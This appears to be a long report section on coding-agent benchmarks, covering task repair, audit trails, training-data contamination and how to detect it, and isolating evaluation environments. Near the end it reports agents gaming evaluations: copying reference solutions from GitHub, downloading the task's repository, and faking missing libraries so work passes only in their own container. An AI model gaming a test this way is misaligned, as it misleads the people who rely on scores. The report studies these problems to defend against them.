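
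The repairs changed the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points and their ranks by up to three places, though the overall order stayed much the same. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Agents passed each of these at most 15% of the time before the repairs and more than half the time once the tests accepted valid solutions. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solved hard tasks.

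Buchanan and colleagues used agents to find possible faults, and maintainers approved every change. The agents found 20 of the 28 tasks that maintainers eventually repaired, and also flagged about 15 others. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy, because its findings helped determine which tasks were repaired. On 34 tasks from a different collection, the agents reported 14 faults, and people confirmed 12 of them.

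These error rates matter when reading large automated surveys. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 168 benchmarks, lists a major finding for 77 of the 225 exercises in Aider's polyglot set. That makes the set a good candidate for closer review, but the number of broken exercises could be much lower or higher than 77. Drift is easier to detect automatically. Rerunning the reference solutions exposed every Terminal-Bench task that had drifted, although auditors based on cheaper models often disagreed about which ones had.

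### Repair, removal or a second score

Removing a flawed task is quick and leaves the other tasks unchanged. But removal can narrow a benchmark, as it did when OpenAI's screening left SWE-bench Verified with mostly small, well-described fixes. Evaluators who remove tasks independently also end up testing on different subsets. Epoch AI runs 484 of the Verified tasks, while OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 and Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489.

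Repairing flawed tasks preserves more of the original variety than discarding them, but takes more work. On SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. If a hidden test checked behaviour that the request didn't mention, they added the behaviour to the request without saying how to implement it. They didn't loosen tests to fit a request, and they discarded tasks whose tests checked the wrong thing. They also discarded 33 tasks whose tests were too incomplete, because the engineers weren't writing new tests.

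One repaired task comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The request told agents to keep application names as they found them, so agents reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample`. None of the earlier setups had solved the task, but all five systems shown for that task did after an engineer added an instruction to remove the `.app` ending.

To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the edited request. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of 102 tasks, checked its changes with trial runs of models, which is weaker evidence because a model may remember the original fix. A passing solution from the engineer shows that the request contains enough information, but a request that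 gives away the solution would also pass this check, so a reviewer still has to look for unnecessary hints.

Repairing a task changes what a benchmark score means. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbering each release, freezing the exact contents of its tasks and publishing a list of changes. If a repair makes a task easier or harder, the maintainers record the change in difficulty and don't adjust the task to restore its old pass rate.

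A second score on a clean subset is the cheapest way to use an audit, because anyone with results for individual tasks can calculate it without running the agents again. Suppose that an audit finds overly strict tests in 80 of a benchmark's 500 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed tasks passed (of 80) | 10 | 40 |
| Sound tasks passed (of 420) | 390 | 355 |
| Score on all 500 tasks | 80% | 79% |
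| Score on the 420 sound tasks | 93% | 85% |

The agents seem almost equal on the full set, but A is clearly ahead on the sound tasks. B's success on the flawed tasks is a warning sign, since passing them often depends on guessing or remembering arbitrary details. Publishing both scores lets readers compare them with older results and see how much the flaws affect the outcome. The sound tasks will usually be easier as a group than the full set, so the score on them shouldn't be read as a corrected version of the full score.

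Benchmark builders who have the staff should repair tasks with incomplete requests and remove those with unreliable tests. Until they finish, the second score is a useful warning to readers.

### The case for publishing an audit trail

Outsiders can calculate a clean score only if they know which tasks the auditors rejected. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdicts on individual tasks. He proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" and wants these details to accompany every score:

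- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- which unstated details its tests require;
- what the builder did to keep the answers from leaking;
- how uncertain the score is;
- a second score, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra's main reason is that people far from the research use these scores. He imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the product, unaware that some tasks had faulty tests. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, for example, reported a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without describing the tasks or how they were checked.

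A public record of faults would also reduce duplicated work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, before OpenAI published its audit. The LessWrong poster had reported faults to the project and received no reply. With a shared record, each group could have started from what others had already found.

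Skilled labour is the largest cost of checking and auditing tasks. Dan and colleagues' 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. Maintainers spent much longer writing each FrontierCode task, at least 40 hours, but reviews have to be repeated because of drift and stronger agents. OpenAI's July audit required 1,430 individual reviews by engineers, which a small academic team might not be able to afford.

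Published verdicts can also be wrong, as the disagreement between OpenAI's two reviews shows, so each should come with evidence that others can check. Dan and colleagues' engineers cited the file and line behind every decision. A vendor might still choose whichever subset favours its product. To prevent this, the benchmark's maintainers should define the clean subset and keep one official list.

Disclosure is hardest for private tasks, because listing the details that hidden tests require gives away part of the answers. A builder could instead publish the number of faults of each kind and how reviewers found them, and let an outside auditor inspect the full record in confidence. Readers would have to trust the auditor, but they would know more than from a score alone.

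## How tasks get into training data and how to detect it

A sound task with a fair grader can still give a misleading score if the answer was in the model's training data. *Contamination* means that a model was trained on a benchmark's tasks, their solutions, or close copies of either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several places where public tasks end up, including training corpora, fine-tuning sets and prompt libraries. Coding tasks reach a model's training data by four main routes, and a filter that blocks one can miss the others.

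### Four routes into the training data

The least obvious route into training data is the project's own later code. Developers of coding models usually collect recent snapshots of repositories so the models learn current versions of libraries. A snapshot taken after a bug fix contains the fix, even if the training data includes no issue, pull request or benchmark file. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found that more than 85% of the source repositories were in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. More than half of the fixes were still in the projects' code. Release notes give some of the same information in plain English, such as the name of a new parameter and the version that introduced it.

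The second way tasks get into training data is through the original issue and its fix. GitHub links the bug report, the discussion, the code change and the tests, so a model trained on those pages can learn which fix belongs to which report.

The third route into training data is through copies of the benchmark, which include the reference solutions and tests. For *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), Yang, Qin and colleagues ran 40 web searches in August 2026 for 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 35 of the searches, the top ten results included a page linked to the task, and 7 searches led directly to the solution. The answers are therefore easy to find, but this doesn't show that any developer trained on them.

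The fourth route is *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. This requires huge numbers of coding tasks with automatic graders, and merged changes in public projects are an obvious source.

### How one developer builds and filters training tasks

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for Beam, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its mined coding tasks go through these steps:

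1. An agent starts from a repository as it was just before a merged change. It reads the change, the tests and the build files, and works out how to run the project.
2. The agent packages the repository in a container with a request, a reference solution and a grader.
3. Software confirms that the grader fails the old code and passes the reference solution.
4. Other models look for vague requests and for tests that are too strict or too weak. Reflection AI repairs some of the requests and discards tasks that still have faults.
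5. Reflection AI removes tasks that a reference model solves reliably, and tasks whose identity or code change matches a held-out evaluation.

This is close to how SWE-bench was built, but agents do most of the work. Reflection AI also added tasks from commercial vendors and from seven open collections, including SWE-Gym and SWE-smith. Across all subjects, it started with several million tasks and kept nearly one million.

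Reflection AI also compares texts to find copies of evaluations. In the first stage of training, the filter breaks each evaluation sample into overlapping runs of 13 tokens. It removes any training document that contains at least 30% of a sample's distinct runs. For reinforcement learning, it breaks texts into runs of seven characters and calculates their *Jaccard similarity*:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

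A and B are the sets of runs in the two texts, so J is the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either. The filter removes a training task if its J with any evaluation sample is at least 0.80. Two texts with equally many distinct runs must share about 89% of them to reach 0.80. If a document contains a whole request but has ten times as many runs, J is 0.1 and the filter keeps the document. The 13-token filter would catch it, because that filter measures only how much of the evaluation sample appears in the document. Reflection AI acknowledges that the Jaccard filter also misses paraphrases and translations.

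Text comparison does little to catch a project's later code, which may contain the fix. If the comparison uses an issue's text, the repaired source file will have almost nothing in common with it. Removing the whole repository from the training data addresses this, and Reflection AI does so for the software-engineering data in a middle stage of Beam's training. Removing only the held-out task leaves other tasks from the same repository in the data. A model could train on dozens of other Django changes and become very familiar with Django without seeing the change it is tested on.

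### Knowing the codebase, the fix or the tests

Exposure can teach a model different things, and they don't distort a score equally.

| What the model knows | Example from Django | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The codebase | Where the rules for usernames are | It finds the right file sooner |
| The fix | Replace `$` with `\Z` in those rules | It can skip the diagnosis |
| The tests | A test requires a parameter named `edit_only` | It passes a check that a correct fix could fail |

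Knowledge of the codebase is the closest to ordinary expertise. Experienced Django developers have it too, and it's useful to a company that builds on Django, but it won't help with another company's private code. Knowledge of the tests distorts a score the most, because it lets a model pass overly strict tests that reject other correct solutions.

### Asking the model to recite the answer

In February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, request, reference solution and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details, and could change its approach after each reply or supply the opening words of the next reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task the replies contained. A second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away in the strongest cases, and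 people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

Gemini produced the clearest example. GPT-5's prompt to it contained only the ID django-11099, which belongs to the task about usernames that end in a line break. Gemini returned the change from `$` to `\Z`, the correct line numbers and a close match for the issue's title, none of which can be worked out from the ID alone. The number in the ID is the pull request's number, so Gemini could have learned the connection from GitHub or from a copy of the benchmark.

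The GPT-5.2 example is weaker. For django-11451, GPT-5 revealed most of the issue's title, which asks Django not to query the database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 proposed returning early `if username is None or password is None`, and OpenAI calls this the exact reference solution. The line matches, but GPT-5.2 put it before the code that looks for a username under another field name, so logins that use another field name would fail. The developers put it after that code. A programmer could also have written much of this fix from the hint, although the password check is a distinctive detail.

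For astropy-13236, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the four lines below it word for word. Claude clearly knew the codebase, but this is poor evidence that it knew the fix. The fix deleted those lines, so they were already in the old version of Astropy, and GPT-5's question had described the change.

OpenAI's best evidence that recall affects scores came from ordinary attempts at the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, django-14725, the hidden tests require the `edit_only` parameter, which isn't explicitly requested in the task. GPT-5.2's reasoning described the parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django's release notes. An agent without that knowledge could have fixed the reported problem and still failed.

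Probing can prove that a model memorised something, but it can't show how much the model's score depends on memorisation. An agent taking the benchmark doesn't get the 15 turns of coaching that OpenAI's probing allowed, and OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks affected. A model that recites nothing may still have been trained on the task, because it can use what it learned without being able to quote it. OpenAI found signs of contamination much more rarely on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model recited a complete reference solution, but models may still have been trained on those tasks.

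Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* how often models recall benchmark tasks. They showed each model a task's ID and a small part of the issue, then revealed more in each round. People checked every answer for details the model hadn't yet been shown. Every model showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled the code change or the tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes tasks where the model only named an affected file or function, which it could sometimes guess. Running the same procedure on tasks too new for the models to have seen would show how often such guesses succeed.

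### Measuring memorised code

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, tested recall by giving models the code that comes just before each change and asking them to continue it. A task counted as compromised if the model reproduced at least one changed section exactly. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude Opus 4. Many of the changes are only a line or two, so some matches are probably good guesses rather than recall.

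They also deleted the functions each fix had changed and asked models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. In Claude Opus 4's answers, 34.9% of the five-token sequences matched the developers' code on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects and 13.9% on tasks from other popular projects. On the newer tasks, most models' answers were slightly closer to the faulty code than to the repaired code, which suggests their training data included the old version but not the fix.

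Text matching is a noisy way to detect recited code. Yang, Qin and colleagues built a stricter scorer, and people checked its results. The scorer flagged two cases of DeepSeek-V4-Flash recalling the right fix, but both were false alarms. The researchers also couldn't establish that the scorer caught enough of the real cases, so they drew no conclusions from it.

A model can recall a fix without reproducing it exactly. *BloomAPR* (2025) reports that, on a public collection of Java bugs called *Defects4J* and in a setting designed to let memory help, repair systems produced plausible fixes for 54–83% of the bugs but reproduced only 6–23% of the developers' fixes exactly. The researchers don't treat even the results from this setting as proof of memorisation, because familiar repair patterns also help.

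*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes comparing a model's answers across separate sessions. The answers should be the same each time if the model memorised the solution, and vary somewhat if it reasoned independently. But a bug with an obvious one-line fix would also get the same answer every time, so this test is probably more informative for larger changes.

### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

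A model that has never seen a repository should struggle to name the file that contains a bug. Liang and colleagues gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic only a project's name and the issue text, and asked for the path of one file. An answer was correct if the developers' fix had changed that file. OpenAI's o3 did best, answering correctly for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the tasks | Range across the ten models | Average |
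|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 67% |
| The rest of SWE-bench (a sample) | 57–71% | 64% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 43–59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 46–56% | 50% |

These figures come from the paper's chart. The text differs slightly for the last two groups, giving 50–68% for the newer issues and at most 53% for the other projects.

Liang and colleagues see evidence that models have memorised both individual tasks and the 12 SWE-bench projects. The drop on newer issues is consistent with memorisation of individual tasks. The chart gives little support for memorisation of the projects, because models did no better on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects than on issues from other projects. Special knowledge of those 12 projects should have helped with their newer issues too.

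The gap could have other explanations. One is that 27% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified mention the correct path. But the gap remained when Liang and colleagues excluded issues that mention paths or imports, with o3 scoring 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on other projects. Another explanation is that the engineers who screened SWE-bench Verified kept the clearest issues, which make the file easier to guess.

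Yang, Qin and colleagues designed a fairer comparison by pairing each benchmark task with another bug fix from the same project. The two fixes were merged within a year of each other and were similar in size and issue length. The researchers dropped any pair in which either issue revealed the file's name, which left 100 pairs. Each model had three guesses per task.

| Model | Benchmark tasks | Matched tasks | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
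|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 points | −3 to +23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 points | −7 to +21 |

Both gaps are in the direction Liang and colleagues found, but both intervals include zero, so the result is compatible with a large effect or none. The matched fixes are also public, so the models may have trained on them too. The comparison can therefore detect only an extra advantage on the benchmark's own tasks, not knowledge the models have of both groups.

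In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) ran the test on two Claude models, once with the issue alone and once with a list of the project's file paths. A model that fails only without the list may understand the bug but not know the file names.

### Comparing older and newer tasks

A model can't have memorised a fix that didn't exist when its training data ended. If its score is much lower on tasks from after that date, contamination is one possible reason. This comparison is easy to run on any benchmark that records task dates, if the model's developer discloses the training cutoff. Some models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, have no documented cutoff.

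Newer tasks also differ from older ones in ways unrelated to contamination. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 tasks created after its release. Memory probably doesn't explain the whole 29.5-point gap, because the newer tasks come from a different benchmark and nobody selected them for clear issues, as OpenAI's reviewers did for SWE-bench Verified. Even within one project, newer bugs may be harder because developers have already fixed the simple ones.

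Wu and colleagues avoid the need for newer tasks by checking whether each old fix was still in the project at the model's training cutoff. Developers sometimes rewrite or remove a fix, so a recent snapshot of the project may not contain it. BenchChecker looks for these missing fixes in two stages.

The first stage estimates whether the model trained on the repository at all. The software picks pieces of code that appear repeatedly in the project, rarely appear elsewhere and are hard to predict from context. It then gives the model the beginning of each piece and checks whether the next word appears among its answers. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed with probability P₀ on each probe, the chance of at least k successes in n probes is

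p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

For example, if P₀ is 0.1 and the model succeeds on 6 of 20 probes, p is about 0.011. So many successes would be unlikely without exposure to the project. The formula assumes that the probes are independent, which is only roughly true of code from one project.

The second stage compares the developers' fix with the last snapshot before the cutoff. If the text comparison is inconclusive, the software inserts the snapshot's version into the faulty code and runs the tests. When Wu and colleagues tried the method on three open models with known training data, it ranked a contaminated task above a clean one about 90% of the time.

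They then removed the contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified and rescored leading submissions. On tasks that engineers expected to take one to four hours, the success rates of the top ten fell by more than 20% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to below 40%). But that group has only about 40 tasks, so if more than half of those fixes are still in their projects, no more than about 20 tasks remain. The remaining tasks are also unusual in that somebody later replaced the code, perhaps because it was in a difficult part of the project.

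### Changing the task and keeping the bug

Another way to separate memory from skill is to disguise a task without changing what the agent has to repair. Chen and colleagues altered SWE-bench Verified in four ways. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug. For the renaming, which might turn Django's `QuerySet` into `LedgerSuite`, software replaced the names in everything the agent read and restored the originals in its commands. For the reordered and rewritten versions, tests confirmed that the bug was still there and that everything else worked as before.

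| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (share of tasks solved) | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue | 0 | 0 | −2.0 points |
| New names | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Reordered definitions | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points with all four changes, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall.

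Rewording the issues made almost no difference, so benchmark builders can't expect it to solve the contamination problem. Renaming had the largest effect. More than 80% of the agents' extra actions went into searching and reading, which suggests that the familiar names had helped them find the relevant code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times.

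These results are better evidence of familiarity with the codebase than of memorised fixes. The renamed version would also be harder for an engineer who had never used Django, because `LedgerSuite` describes a set of database queries less well than `QuerySet`. GPT-5.4-mini also lost 4.6 points out of 100 when Chen and colleagues renamed and altered three projects outside SWE-bench and asked it questions about their code.

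Chen and colleagues tested this objection on the 110 newer tasks, where GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% both with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder to solve. But 17.3% is only 19 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss here would be four or five tasks, which ordinary variation between runs could hide.

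### Searching public datasets for copies

A benchmark builder can look for duplicates without running the model being evaluated. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE with 499,647 records from 93 public software-engineering datasets. They matched commits and task identifiers, and measured how similar the requests and code were in meaning. A language model then reviewed the closest pairs and found no duplicates, though a minority of the tasks involve the same component as a public task. The team also monitors the original projects in case a developer publishes an overlapping change.

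Comparing tasks by meaning can catch paraphrases, unlike the filters Reflection AI used for reinforcement learning. It's also the only one of these methods that a benchmark builder can finish before any model has seen the task. But it can't find copies in private data, such as the tasks bought from vendors that Beam was trained on, or show whether models have trained on the surrounding code.

### How much does recall raise a score?

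Memorising a fix raises a model's score only on tasks it would otherwise have failed. If a model has memorised the fixes for 18% of a benchmark's tasks but could have solved 80% of those anyway, memorisation adds at most 3.6 percentage points (0.18 × 0.20) to its score. This may be why memorisation gave the three Claude models no measurable advantage on BOBA-Bench.

OpenAI's 31 "almost impossible" tasks make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them through recall, they inflated its score by 6.2 points. That is a rough upper limit for these tasks, since some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses. It doesn't count any ordinary tasks that GPT-5.2 could solve only because it remembered the fix.

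Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview estimates the effect of contamination on scores by examining the code that agents submit. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of that analysis, a Claude model compares each submission with the reference solution and estimates the probability that the agent had memorised it. The Claude model treats identical comments as strong evidence and discounts code that any competent programmer would write. Anthropic then removes every task flagged for any model from all the models' scores, and repeats this with stricter and looser thresholds. The summary's page on SWE-bench reports Anthropic's conclusion that contamination doesn't explain the new model's improvement.

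This is a sensible check on a comparison between models, because it removes the same tasks for every model. But it depends on recognising memorised code, and Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so reliably from the finished change. A model can work out the developers' solution from the issue, or remember the idea behind a fix and implement it differently. Agents also revise their code many times before submitting it, which makes its origin harder to trace.

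The studies also disagree about whether contamination is inflating scores more over time. OpenAI argued in February 2026 that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure in training. But Wu and colleagues found that removing contaminated tasks lowered success rates by 40% for systems from 2023 and only 5% for those from 2025, and they infer that newer models generalise better. The smaller drop could partly be because a system that solves most tasks of both kinds can't score much lower on the clean ones. OpenAI could still be right about the last few points at the top of the leaderboard, where some of the remaining tasks require details that a model can only guess or remember.

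Contamination could plausibly inflate recent models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by several points, but the evidence doesn't support a more precise figure. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two systems with close scores, but it can't explain the rise from 2% in 2023 to about 80% in early 2026.

A model developer could measure the effect much more directly. Reflection AI already trains small models to test whether a new data source improves Beam. It could train two such models that differ only in whether their data includes a benchmark's projects and fixes, then run both on the benchmark. The difference in scores would probably be larger for a full-sized model, since Liang and colleagues found that the strongest Claude model they tested reproduced the most code.

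## Keeping tasks out of training data and answers out of reach

An agent can get the answer to a task from its model's training data or find it while working. These two problems need separate defences. No existing model can have trained on a task written last week, but the answer may be in a folder the agent can open. Restricting what the agent can access doesn't help if the fix was in the model's training data.

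### Writing changes that nobody has published

ExpertCrowd-SWE keeps its solutions unpublished, so models can't learn them from a later version of the project or its pull requests. Vrdoljak and colleagues found no copies of the tasks among 499,647 public records. Those records all came from benchmark datasets, though, so the search would have missed the same change in an abandoned pull request or somebody's personal copy of the project.

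Someone can also publish a solution later, especially if the task is based on an issue that is still open, so the team has to keep watching the original projects.

This defence doesn't cover the surrounding code, which Vrdoljak and colleagues accept is probably in training data.

### Holding tasks back

Model developers can train on any published task, even if its solution was new. Toptal has therefore released only 24 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks, with their containers, graders and results, and holds out the other 76. Researchers can also reveal a private task by describing it, so Deng and colleagues used only the public part of SWE-Bench Pro for their detailed analyses.

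Held-out tasks still leave the builder's computers whenever a commercial model attempts them. The model runs on its provider's servers, so the harness has to send the request, the files the agent reads and the changes it makes. Toptal ran seven models five times on each task, or about 380 sessions per model on the 76 held-out tasks. Those sessions didn't include the hidden tests or reference solutions, but some probably contain working solutions.

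Using a model as a grader exposes more of the benchmark to the model's provider. Heiner and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol the hidden rubric and the author's notes for each sudo L7 task, and two other OpenAI models are on the leaderboard. A provider's terms may rule out training on such data, but the benchmark's builder usually can't check whether the provider complies. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem for the open models they tested by hosting those models themselves.

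### What a gap between public and hidden scores can show

A model that trained on the public tasks should do better on them than on the hidden ones, so comparing the two scores looks like a simple test for contamination. Suppose that a model solves 70% of 24 public tasks and 60% of 76 hidden ones. If each task counts as passed or failed, the 95% margin on the gap is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 24 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 76) ≈ 0.21

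The gap is therefore 10 points, plus or minus 21. The model could be anywhere from 11 points worse to 31 points better on public tasks, so the split alone can't show contamination.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small public set. With 24 public tasks and an unlimited number of hidden ones, the margin would still be 18 points. Reducing it to 10 points would take about 170 tasks in each set. At the same scores, SWE-Bench Pro's original sets of 731 public and 858 held-out tasks would give a margin of about 5 points. But the two sets come from different projects, which could also cause a gap between their scores.

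Partial credit and repeated runs make the comparison more precise. Claude Opus 5.5's score on all 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks has a margin of error of 4.7 points. If its scores vary equally in both sets, the margin of error for the difference between the two sets would be about 11 points, still slightly too wide to confirm a 10-point gap.

Even a clear gap might only mean that the public tasks are easier. To check this, the builder can run several models on all the tasks before publishing any. If those models also score 10 points higher on the tasks that later become public, training on the published tasks did not cause the gap. If the gap appears only in models trained after publication, contamination is a more likely explanation. The builder should save the results for each task, because providers withdraw old models.

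### Collecting new tasks continually

Another defence is to keep collecting changes that developers merged after a model's training ended. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe a system at the cloud-computing company Nebius that automates the SWE-bench recipe:

1. It started with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 projects, mostly written in Python. Filters similar to SWE-bench's left about 153,400 candidates.
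2. A language model read each project's files and wrote installation instructions, then revised them if the installation or the tests failed. This worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects.
3. Software ran the tests with and without the developers' fix and kept the tasks that behaved correctly. This left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects.
4. Another model, trained on the human ratings from SWE-bench Verified, labelled each task for clarity, difficulty and the fairness of its tests.

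The labels are a weak substitute for human review. On 413 examples that the model hadn't trained on, its clarity labels were right 79% of the time, but about 80% of those examples belonged to one category, so always choosing that category would have been about as accurate. Its labels for the fairness of the tests were right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer.

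Nebius uses part of this supply for a leaderboard where readers can choose a range of task dates. The leaderboard page, SWE-rebench (2026), marks a result in red if it includes tasks created before the model's release. The rule is cautious because training usually ends some time before release.

The batches have been small. The February 2026 batch had 57 tasks from 46 projects, and the top ten systems scored between 60.0% and 65.3%, a difference of about three tasks. In the same month, Nebius removed its limit of 80 steps per attempt and began telling agents the names of functions that some tests call. A change in scores since January could therefore come from the new tasks or the new rules. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.5 have no February score.

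The next update covered March, April and part of May. According to AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, it added 110 tasks and replaced the small monthly updates with larger batches. Andriushchenko's *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (2026) reports that the collection had 860 tasks with ready-made containers by late June 2026. A similar project, SWE-bench-Live (2025), also planned monthly updates and had reached 1,565 tasks from 164 repositories by June 2025.

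A model cannot have memorised the fix for a task that is newer than its training data. But this protection lasts only until developers train the next models, and Nebius released its 21,336 tasks partly for use in reinforcement learning. The fix is also already on GitHub when the evaluation starts, so an agent with internet access may be able to look it up.

### Licences, markers and encrypted files

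Some defences work only if model developers cooperate. One is SWE-Bench Pro's use of copyleft projects. A licence can't stop anyone from downloading the code, and the law is unsettled on whether training on the code breaks the licence's terms. SWE-rebench instead uses only projects with permissive licences, which make the tasks easier to republish, and relies on the tasks' dates to keep them out of training data.

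The private startup code in SWE-Bench Pro is better protected because model developers can't collect it from the public web. But when Scale AI tests a commercial model, the code still reaches that model's provider.

A *canary string* is a long random marker that a builder puts in every benchmark file. Developers who want to keep the benchmark out of their training data can search for the string and remove any document that contains it. Anyone can also give a model the first half of the string and ask for the rest. A correct answer is strong evidence that the model trained on a marked file. A model that fails may still have trained on a copy without the string, or on a marked file without memorising the string. The string also can't protect a mined task's original fix, which is in the project's own files, where the builder can't add the string.

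Builders can also publish the tasks as an encrypted archive with the password beside it. Web crawlers then collect unreadable data, while researchers can still open the files. The protection fails if one user posts the decrypted tasks online, and it doesn't stop a developer from decrypting them for training.

### Rewording requests so that search can't find them

If a request repeats a public issue word for word, an agent or a developer can find the original with a web search. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rewrites every request in the casual style of a colleague to try to prevent this. In one task, a product manager wants to know whether new checkout text worked better and asks the agent not to count purchases made long afterwards. The request includes no file name and no exact cutoff.

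Rewording a request protects only against agents searching for its text. It may add little in Tencent's own evaluation, where the agents have no web search tool. It also seems to have little effect on whether a model remembers answers from training, since rewording the issues in SWE-bench Verified barely changed scores in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The effect could be larger for the WorkBuddy requests, which differ more from their sources because they also leave out the cause of the problem.

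How exposed a task is depends mainly on where its code came from. WorkBuddy Bench has 80 tasks for repository-level coding:

| Source of the task | Tasks | What a model may have seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| A real commit in a project such as Django or Flask | 34 | The developers' fix, which is also the reference solution |
| A new version of part of an existing library, written without copying its code | 24 | The original library |
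| Code and data invented for the benchmark | 22 | Nothing specific before release |

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have seen the original commits. Elsewhere, they say that the tasks use content excluded from training data before the release, but this is very unlikely to be true of public fixes in Django.

The results suggest that models weren't simply reciting those fixes. Bug fixes, which come from real projects, averaged 47%, among the lowest scores of any category, while one category of invented data-processing tasks averaged 94%. Memory may still have helped some, since the bug fixes would probably have been harder anyway.

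### Answers within reach during the run

Dan and colleagues found a leading model copying reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The model could apparently have solved most of the 351 without copying, but the 114 it failed make up about 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, so copying still made a large difference to its score.

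SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair, produced a similar result. Dan and colleagues report that after its builders blocked leaks, 186 of one model's successes became failures, while 15 failures became successes. Ordinary variation between runs would probably have produced more balanced numbers.

Models differ in how often they look for outside help, so a benchmark builder can't assume that a leak is harmless just because one model rarely used it. In a later test with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of those.

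| Where the agent can find the answer | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Later commits in the repository's history | Delete everything after the starting commit, including other branches | An installed package may contain a newer version of the project |
| Code-hosting sites, package downloads and web search | Let the container connect only to the model while the agent works | The harness may have web tools that run outside the container |
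| Hidden tests, rubrics and reference solutions | Add them only after the agent has finished | A program that the agent left running may still be active |

The containers for both SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro originally included repository history with later commits that contained the fix. Builders should keep the earlier history where they can, because engineers use it to learn why the code looks as it does.

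Allowing connections only to the model is safer than blocking a list of known sites, since any such list will be incomplete. SWE-rebench turned off web search for Claude Code and Codex but couldn't do so for another agent, Junie, so the team checked by hand that Junie's runs hadn't relied on web search beyond the task's original GitHub repository. That exception is worrying because the repository contains the developers' fix.

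With the network closed, some agents that couldn't download a library made a fake version of it outside the project's code. Their work passed in the container they had used but failed when Dan and colleagues graded it in a clean one. A benchmark that blocks downloads therefore needs a dependency cache and a separate container for grading.

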